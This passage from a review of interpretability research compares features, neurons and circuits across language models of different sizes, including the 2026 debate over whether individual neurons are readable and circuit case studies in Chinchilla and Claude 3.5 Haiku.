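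Matches between single-token features are weak evidence that two models process text in similar ways, because representing a token is useful to any model that reads it. More abstract features match less well, and these are the ones interpretability researchers would most like to carry over to a stronger model. Two features can have a lower correlation and still represent the same concept. For example, both may respond to legal disputes but differ in which disputes activate them most.

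Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba completes a repeated sequence, the task that induction heads perform in transformers. Mamba uses the same algorithm as transformers but implements it with different components. When A is followed by B, a transformer combines the two at B, while Mamba does so one token later. Someone relying on the transformer circuit would have predicted the algorithm correctly but looked for this step at the wrong token.

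### Feature spaces at different sizes

In a 2024 paper, later revised to add more controls, Lan's group asked whether matched features are arranged the same way in different models. They paired SAE features by correlation, then removed pairs that activated most strongly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top-activating token in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. They compared the arrangement of the remaining features using their decoder directions.

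For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was only 0.195, though its baseline was close to zero. Middle layers agreed best in most comparisons. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) repeated the Gemma comparison and found similar peaks, 0.73 for SVCCA and 0.22 for RSA, with much lower scores in the early and late layers.

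Groups of related features also often agreed. In Pythia 70M and 160M, emotion features scored 0.83 and country features 0.72. Between two generations of Gemma with 2 billion parameters, country features scored 0.39, which was not clearly above the shuffled score of 0.17. A combined set of country and people features scored 0.03, below its baseline. Son and colleagues suggested that models rarely group these concepts together. But this score came from layers 10 and 19, while the combined sets that scored well came from layer 10 of both models, so the choice of layer could also explain the difference.

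The evidence does not support the conclusion by Son's group that practitioners could build interpretability tools on the 2-billion-parameter model and use them unchanged on the larger one. SVCCA finds the best alignment between two spaces before scoring them, so a high score means that some transformation would line them up, not that they already coincide. The two models' residual streams even have different widths, 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions.

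The quality of the SAEs can affect similarity scores more than the difference between the models does. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same Pythia 70M model from different seeds, SVCCA between corresponding layers averaged only 0.376, about half of what they found between the two sizes of Gemma. They had trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia ones. In one of their controls, features from a randomly initialised Pythia hardly resembled those of the trained model. This result is weaker evidence because the control used the same short SAE training, which left few usable feature pairs even between trained models.

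Matching by correlation is also less reliable for rare features. The Gemma comparison used 22,500 tokens, so a feature that is active on one token in 20,000 would fire about once. If two features each fire only on the same token, their correlation is 1, whatever they would respond to in other text. Lan's group reports that changing the number of tokens did not change the scores drastically, but the scores measure similarity between whole sets of features, so individual pairs could still be wrong.

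### Why few neurons match when the spaces are similar

Rotation partly explains how a universal share of only 1% to 5% can be consistent with a similarity of 0.70. Suppose two models carry the same 3,072 independent signals. The first model has one signal per unit, and the second spreads the signals over its units by a random rotation. Each unit in the first model then has a correlation of about ±1/√3072, or 0.018, with a typical unit in the second, and its best match would be only about 0.06. A similarity measure that ignores rotation would still score the two models as identical.

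The similarity scores also reflect selection, because they describe only the pairs that remained after Lan's group filtered them. Typically about 20% remained, and for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B only 7% did. A score of 0.70 is therefore possible even if most features have no good match, and "similar feature spaces" is better read as "similar arrangement of the features that match".

A linear transformation can align the spaces spanned by the matched features fairly well, as measured by SVCCA, but the distances between individual features agree only weakly, as measured by RSA. It is therefore reasonable to look for a familiar group of features, such as those for emotions, in a large model, but not to assume that a particular neuron, or the exact distance between two concepts, will be the same.

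### Moving features with a linear map

If two spaces differ mainly by a linear transformation, it should be possible to move a feature from one model to the other. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They then ran the lower layers of one model, mapped the output, and fed it into the upper layers of the other. The table gives the next-token prediction loss (lower is better).

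| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

For GPT-2, the combined model that uses the small model's early layers and the large model's later layers performs almost exactly as well as the small model alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits performance. That cannot fully explain the Gemma result, because the combined Gemma model is worse than either original. On average, it gives the correct token a probability about 2.5 times lower than the 9-billion-parameter model does. The Gemma maps also connect layers about three quarters of the way up, while the others connect layers nearer the middle, so these results do not show that maps get worse as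 models grow.

The same maps can convert a smaller model's entire SAE for use in a larger model. One maps the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space, where the SAE reconstructs it, and another maps the reconstruction back. In Gemma, the converted SAE left as much as 42% of the variance in activations unexplained, partly because it can detect and write along only 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. The converted SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. In Pythia, an SAE initialized with converted weights needed 30% to 50% less compute to reach about 90% of variance explained than one initialized randomly.

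Chen's group had mixed results moving individual directions from one Gemma model to another. Directions that make a model answer in a particular language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for languages more common in text. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of feature transfer by rewriting sentences, keeping their structure but changing their subject. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called features that were active on every version structural and the rest semantic. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more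 specific meanings. That is plausible, but the experiment started with the smaller model's features, so it shows which of those failed to transfer and does not directly show what the larger model added.

### Different answers for content and location

The studies above mostly measure how similar two models are overall. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) separated the effects of the task, the programming language and the model. It compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 grammatical concepts in Python, such as loops and imports, and 57 in Rust.

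For each concept, Wilam wrote two sets of prompts. One set used the construct, and the control set contained its keyword in another context, such as "for" inside a comment. The circuit for a concept consisted of the MLP units that exceeded a fixed activation level on every prompt that used the construct. Wilam then calculated the fraction of these units that did not respond to the control prompts. A high fraction means the model treats the construct differently from the bare word.

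- Task: the two models largely agreed on which concepts had high fractions, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.
- Language: the average fraction was two to three times higher for Rust than for Python in both models.
- Model: the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, whichever language the code was in.

Wilam concludes that separately trained models represent the same concepts but can differ in where and how they process them. If so, a reviewer could use results from one model to predict which concepts will have dedicated circuits in another, but would have to search for those circuits again.

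The agreement about concepts may come partly from the prompts, because both models saw the same keywords and, according to Wilam, the fraction depends on how ambiguous a keyword is. Running the measure on untrained models would show how much of the correlation the shared keywords explain.

The difference in location is also less certain than it looks. Gurnee's group found that matching neurons usually lie at similar depths, and Wang's group found that a feature in layer l of Pythia most often had its match near layer 2l of Mamba, which has twice as many layers. Wilam's study used a fixed activation level, which could favour different layers in models whose activations grow at different rates. Linear classifiers could distinguish constructs from bare keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy in every layer of Qwen, so the model also holds this information outside the peak. Wilam's two models are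 about the same size, so the study does not test the effect of scale.

### Features without a match

Matching methods work well for finding what two models share, but a larger model's new features would appear only as failed matches. A match can also fail because, for example, the smaller model's SAE missed the feature, the text sample contained too few examples, or one feature in the large model corresponds to several in the small one. Lan and colleagues also used dictionaries of 16,384 entries for both Gemma models, so their comparison could not show whether the larger model has more features.

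A crosscoder is a more direct tool, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that researchers train on two models at once. It has one list of features and a separate decoder for each model. A feature that helps rebuild activations in only one of the models may be exclusive to that model.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applied a crosscoder to a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in activations and found far fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the dense one. The features specific to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared features, and those specific to the dense model were active less often. The paper leaves interpreting these features to future work, so the difference in feature counts could reflect how well the crosscoder fits each architecture.

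*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) adds a test of whether a feature is exclusive to one model. Researchers use a linear map to move the feature's direction into the other model and check whether it steers that model's behaviour the same way. They score the feature from 1 (fully shared) to 5 (highly exclusive). This is better evidence of exclusivity than a missing match because it depends on what the feature does. But a feature can also fail to transfer because the map is poor, as the language directions in Gemma suggest.

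None of these studies counts the features that only the larger of two models has. Counting them would require crosscoders trained on several sizes of one model family, with several seeds for each. The direct comparisons of SAE features also include only models of up to 9 billion parameters, with at most a fourfold difference in size. The lack of a counterpart in a small model would therefore not be a good reason for an interpretability agent to reject a feature it found in a trillion-parameter model.

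## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons are readable

A model's neurons might make sense individually even if few of them recur in other models. For years researchers expected that they would not, based mainly on studies of old or very small models, and that belief led the field to SAEs. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence.

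### The case that neurons are tangled

Much of the persuasive evidence came from two examples in InceptionV1, the cat-and-car neuron (4e:55) and the car detector that feeds a set of dog neurons. The car circuit seemed to explain why polysemantic neurons exist. If the network had stored "car" as a particular combination of dog neurons, a later neuron could recover it from that combination, but anyone who inspected a single dog neuron would find only a puzzling sensitivity to cars.

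*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition if a layer stores its features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Ruling out superposition therefore doesn't show that each neuron represents only one feature.

The figures for whole layers and models were also discouraging. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an account of the essay in the Chinese technology press, reports that researchers once thought people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. When Bricken's group scored the neurons of its one-layer transformer from 0 to 14, the median score was 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, language models wrote the explanations,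 and about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

Turner, Wu and Batson still assumed in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026) that neurons are polysemantic.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Researchers in 2020 relied on feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image to maximise a neuron's response. 高 explains that this procedure can produce misleading images. InceptionV1 trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur can appear in the artificial image even when the neuron detects something else. Cammarata's group tuned the procedure to follow the activations that real photographs produce, and looked at what suppresses each neuron most as well as what excites it.

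On this view, neuron 4e:55 appears to detect V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The "dog" neurons in the other example appear to detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, including cars seen head-on. AI agents traced the car signal by following gradients and ablating connections, and found that it continued into both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to represent the car. He has never seen another circuit of this kind and knows of no published example.

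The argument about the car circuit is the stronger of the two. If the car feature were hidden in the network, a later part of the network should recover it, and researchers can check whether any does. A label such as "V shapes" is easier to fit after the fact, because a broad enough description covers almost any mixture. The fireboat example supports the label, since nobody looking for cats or cars would have thought of it, but the label also has to cover the cat legs that excite the same neuron.

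Cammarata attributes the messiness of InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture, in which later layers "overflow", rather than to a shortage of neurons. When he trained a version with more modern design features, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of size and found all of them broadly legible. A single neuron in a small version responds to many kinds of car, while a large version has separate neurons for specific kinds. If that is right, size affects how specific neurons are, much as dictionary size does for SAE features, but not whether people can read them.

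高 describes a harsher experiment that reduced one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so information could not bypass the bottleneck. All ten neurons were readable but broad. One neuron for curves and rings had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This result goes against the prediction that networks combine unrelated features in the same neuron when they run short of neurons.

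This is a weaker test of superposition than it looks. Superposition works only when few features are active at once, and nearly every photograph contains curves and circles, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect superposition here. A late layer would be a harder test because its features, such as particular dog breeds, are rare. 高 also reports that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons did, and suggests that superposed features may be artefacts of the SAEs. But small dictionaries produce broad features anyway, so the comparison depends on dictionary size.

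Cammarata proposes that the remaining polysemanticity comes from recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect a related thing, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, even though "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

However, loose chains of association can connect almost anything. In another of the essay's examples, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to other yellow things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. If the neuron developed this way and isn't an arbitrary mixture, the intermediate responses should appear in training before the later ones, which a reviewer cannot check with only the finished model. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow in this order.

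### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata's figures for language models depend on how neurons work in recent transformers. In the common design, called SwiGLU, each neuron reads the residual stream vector x along two directions, g and u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and it adds a·w to the stream, where w is a fixed output vector. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron is therefore strongly active only when g·x is positive, and the sign of u·x decides whether it adds w or subtracts it. Cammarata calls these two cases the neuron's poles and interprets each separately.

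In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Cammarata acknowledges how much the figure depends on thresholds. The strongest activations of one neuron concern the *Titanic*, but its weaker ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines, so the number of "jobs" depends on how weak an activation a researcher counts. Some apparent second jobs arose because the checking tool looked only at earlier text and missed that the neuron often fires when the next word is "boat". In small samples limited to strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata warns against treating any such score as more than a rough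 guide.

The older studies counted whole neurons, while the 90% figure counts each neuron's two poles separately. The gap between it and the 1.7% from 2023 therefore doesn't show that neurons became about fifty times more readable. If one pole of a neuron responds to shipwrecks and the other to tax law, the neuron responds to two unrelated topics, but each pole responds to only one. If every neuron were like this, the share responding to a single topic would be 0% counted by neuron and 100% counted by pole.

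The two results also used different criteria for passing. The 1.7% figure depended on how well the language models of 2023 could explain neurons, so even a perfectly orderly neuron would have failed if the explainer was weak. The 90% figure reflects a judgement that the things a pole responds to belong together. The models studied were also different. Separating these causes would require applying the 2023 method to Qwen3-32B and the 2026 method to the older models.

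Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about what that word means. Knowing a neuron's main function may be enough for some purposes, but checking whether a model could ever act on a dangerous concept also requires accounting for weak activations and the 2% to 4% that nobody has explained.

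### Predicting neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Goodfire, the interpretability startup where Cammarata works, followed the essay with more formal measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. (Cammarata is a co-author, and Curt Tigges also led the earlier comparison of circuits across Pythia models.) They described three ways neurons could have been useless as units of analysis: individual neurons might have no identifiable role, they might fire strongly on inputs that no short description covers, or their activity might be impossible to predict.

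They first tested how many activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. At that rate, a loss of 2.00 would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct token a probability about 6% lower.

If activations followed a bell curve, the strongest 7.8% would carry only about 38% of the total squared activation, so the small loss suggests that a few activations are much larger than the rest. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Damage to rare, difficult predictions may still not show up in the average loss, as with SAE reconstructions.

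A model could rely on a few strong neurons and still be unreadable if each of them did several unrelated things. To check whether they did, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drove a neuron's activations and which later components used its output. They grouped activations with similar connections into clusters, which they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few, and the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic. One neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

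Modes are a better unit than lists of the texts that excite a neuron because they show what the rest of the network does with that neuron. But they also change the question, because two kinds of text that look unrelated to a person can belong to the same mode if the model handles them with the same connections. The number of modes also depends on how fine the clustering is.

In the last set of experiments, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a separate judge model made predictions from the description alone.

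- Detection: the judge told passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulation: the judge estimated the neuron's activation token by token. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, putting these estimates in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that was possible to restore.
- Synthesis: from the description, a model wrote text that excited the neuron more than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

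The detection score is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to tell apart from the passages that excite a neuron. Even a description as vague as "places in the western United States" would separate Colorado passages from most other writing. The problem is worse for neurons that rarely fire strongly. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, then among 1,000 passages the judge would flag about 50 that do not excite the neuron and would usually flag the one that does. Only about 2% of the flagged passages would be correct.

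Synthesis is better evidence that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, because the text is new. It is weak evidence that the description is complete, because text about Colorado could produce a record activation without revealing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes. Simulation comes closest to the standard of predicting what an intervention does, but only for strong activations, which were already the easiest to describe.

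All three scores also depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong user testingthewaters praised the work but asked what was in Goodfire's dataset. Developers want interpretability largely to anticipate behaviour in unusual situations, so the post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, system prompts, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. As a minimum standard, it proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does.

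Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's incentives are mixed, though, because it has also promoted the opposite approach. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* introduces Goodfire's founder, Eric Ho, as someone whose team had disentangled superposition. Goodfire's commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it makes work from outside the company more valuable.

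### Reading what a neuron writes

Some of that outside work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream, although judged by its inputs it is a textbook polysemantic neuron. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron fires, did not mention the name.

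In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's. A neuron always adds or subtracts the same vector, so its contribution can be coherent even when it fires in many unrelated situations. The vector shows what the neuron does to the output, but predicting when it will fire still requires accounting for both the password tool and the Gospel.

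Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This counts against the expectation that a few components carry each behaviour, but it supports the view that individual neurons are readable.

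In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, then used them as ready-made tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. A neuron with a misleading label would probably have failed at these tasks, so the results are evidence that the labels are at least partly accurate for the neurons Shone and Dunlap selected.

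### Readable parts and the connections between them

Neurons might be readable even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that well-trained models near full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The stream has much more to compress, since far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than the superposition saved.

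The architecture gives this view some support, since neurons are natural units in a way that the residual stream's coordinates are not. Linsefors's most direct evidence is that VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into subcomponents, finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons. However, VPD might have missed rare subcomponents, just as SAEs miss rare concepts.

If Linsefors is right, describing every neuron would still leave the connections between neurons hard to read. The direct connection from one neuron to a later one is the inner product of the first neuron's output vector and a direction that the second one reads. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016. If 100,000 neurons write to the stream before a given neuron reads it, roughly 270 of them will, by chance, overlap with its reading direction by more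 than three times that amount.

Two components that are never active together on real text can still have a large weight between them. Turner and colleagues call such weights interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A reviewer who saw accurate descriptions of two neurons and a strong connection from one to the other could therefore infer a mechanism that the model never uses. The reviewer could catch the mistake by ablating the first neuron on real text and checking whether the second neuron's activation changes.

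Goodfire does not expect neurons to be enough. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that MLPs were already fairly sparse and tractable, but predicted that researchers would need other tools for the residual stream and attention.

### How many neurons a larger model needs

The 2.9% experiment covered a single model, so it could not show how the result changes with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same idea to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within that limit.

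In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% at 270 million parameters to 21.5% at 27 billion. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.33 million, so the number needed per token rose:

0.379 × 37,000 ≈ 14,000

0.215 × 1,330,000 ≈ 286,000

This is about a twentyfold increase. The model families span different size ranges, so the table's last column gives each rise per tenfold increase in parameters, assuming steady growth between the smallest and largest model.

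| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 4.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 3.8× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.7× |

Cammarata's claim and this result can both be true. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a clear one-line description, a person reading one line per second would need about 80 hours to read the descriptions for a single token, compared with about 4 hours for the smallest Gemma. Agents could read them faster, but someone would still have to summarise what the neurons did together, and that summary could omit something important.

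Most explanations do not need to preserve a model's whole prediction. A researcher may only want to know why it wrote "John", for example. The neuron counts are also upper limits. The rule keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which do not always have the largest effect, so a better rule might need fewer. Researchers at Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful, a result the study cites.

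Part of the rise could come from using a fixed percentage. Larger models usually have lower loss, so a 2.9% increase is smaller in absolute terms. It is about 0.09 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but 0.06 for one with a loss of 2.0. Design also matters, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needed more neurons than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. The number of neurons needed rose with size in every dense family, so it is reasonable to expect it to keep rising in larger dense models, but the rates differ too much to predict the number for a trillion-parameter model.

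Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison. Besides the experts that it chooses for each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. It adds about 512 neurons per layer that their test neither ranked nor removed. Once inneratom-ai counted these, the share that the model kept was

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brought the share needed for the same loss down to 12%. The neurons are still sparse by this measure, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

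The router, the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts, may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sent one expert only computer code, every neuron in that expert would seem to specialise in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens using k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

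None of these counts tests whether the neurons a larger model needs are as readable as those in a smaller one. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% claim. To determine the effect of size, such a study would have to apply the same thresholds to several sizes of one model family. It would also have to include random directions as a control, because people can find plausible meanings for those too.

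## Case studies inside large production models

Researchers trace one behaviour at a time to find out how a large model reaches an answer, because they can't learn this from how many neurons the model needs for each token or what each neuron responds to. A few groups have done this tracing inside large models with methods first developed on small ones.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

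Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They chose a behaviour that smaller models in the same family lack, which is answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam with the letter A, B, C or D. The table gives accuracy when scoring the letter and when scoring the text of the answer.

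| Chinchilla size | Scored on the letter | Scored on the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the 7-billion-parameter model encodes some of the answers but can't connect them to letters. On artificial questions that required only picking the option that matched a given token, the largest model was again the only one to beat chance. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because it is hard for a network to learn.

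Since the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate every component's direct effect on the letters from a single run. For a component with output f, the effect on the token scores is

Δ = W_U f / r

where W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores and r is the factor by which the model rescales that vector. They subtracted the average over the four letters, so that only a preference for one letter counted. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks. Just 45 of these components, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks, supplied 80% of the positive direct effect. When the researchers patched all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question. The expectation that a few components carry a behaviour thus held in a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, at least for the last stage of the circuit. The study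 left out how Chinchilla knows which option is correct, and it used only six exam topics on which the model does especially well.

The important heads attend to the answer letters themselves. An earlier head collects information from the text of the correct option, and what Lieberum and colleagues call correct-letter heads use it to find the matching letter and raise its score. This contradicts a more specific expectation, based on induction heads, that the model would copy each letter onto the text of its option, then find the right text and read off the letter.

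The researchers then tried to work out what these heads match on. After removing the averages, they could compress the heads' queries (at the end of the prompt) and keys (at the letters) to three dimensions without harming performance. The small number of dimensions is less surprising given that four equally common cluster centres that average to zero can span at most three. The researchers guessed that these dimensions represent "nth item in a list".

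If the heads tracked only list position, they should work with any labels. Changing the punctuation between options made little difference. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, however, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and the heads hardly attended to the labels at all. The heads seem to rely partly on a general notion of list position and partly on one specific to A, B, C and D. Tests on ordinary exam questions alone would not have revealed this.

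The researchers also found that patching the two components with the largest direct effects had a much smaller effect when the rest of the model could respond. The cause is unknown, but later components may compensate for the change, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

### How attribution graphs work

The Chinchilla study treated whole attention heads and MLP blocks as units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how to trace a model's computation on a single prompt through features. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced its output.

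1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts what an MLP block will output from what the block reads. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ, where a_k holds the feature activations at layer k.
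2. Put the features in place of the MLP blocks. For the prompt under study, keep the original model's attention patterns and add error terms that make up any difference, so that the output matches exactly.
3. Calculate the connections. With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature affects later ones linearly. If a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
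4. Prune. Dropping the least influential features typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph can still have tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand.
5. Test the graph on the original model by suppressing or activating groups of features and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

The last step matters because the graph describes a substitute for the model. On an 18-layer test model, the best substitute without error terms predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a sample that left out the easiest predictions. Adding error terms makes the substitute's output match the original's, but nobody can interpret those terms. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

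### Rhymes, sums and languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time. They found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they studied.

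Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku considers possible rhymes before it starts a line of poetry, although they had expected it to pick a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line about "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku wrote a different line that led up to "habit", while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time.

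This is strong evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but weaker evidence about how often it does. Lindsey's group found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs similarly lacked features for many London boroughs.

To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, at roughly 92. The other used a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. Someone who had studied the small networks that add by rotation would not have predicted this split, although last digits also wrap around, returning to 0 after 9. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one. A model's account of its own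 method is therefore poor evidence for an explanation of its internals, even when the two agree.

The same last-digit feature was also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. A researcher who labelled the feature from sums alone would have described its computation correctly but missed these other uses.

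Lindsey's group also compared Haiku with a smaller, less capable model. They took paragraphs in English, French and Chinese translation and recorded which features were active in each version. For two versions of a paragraph, the overlap is

features active in both / features active in either

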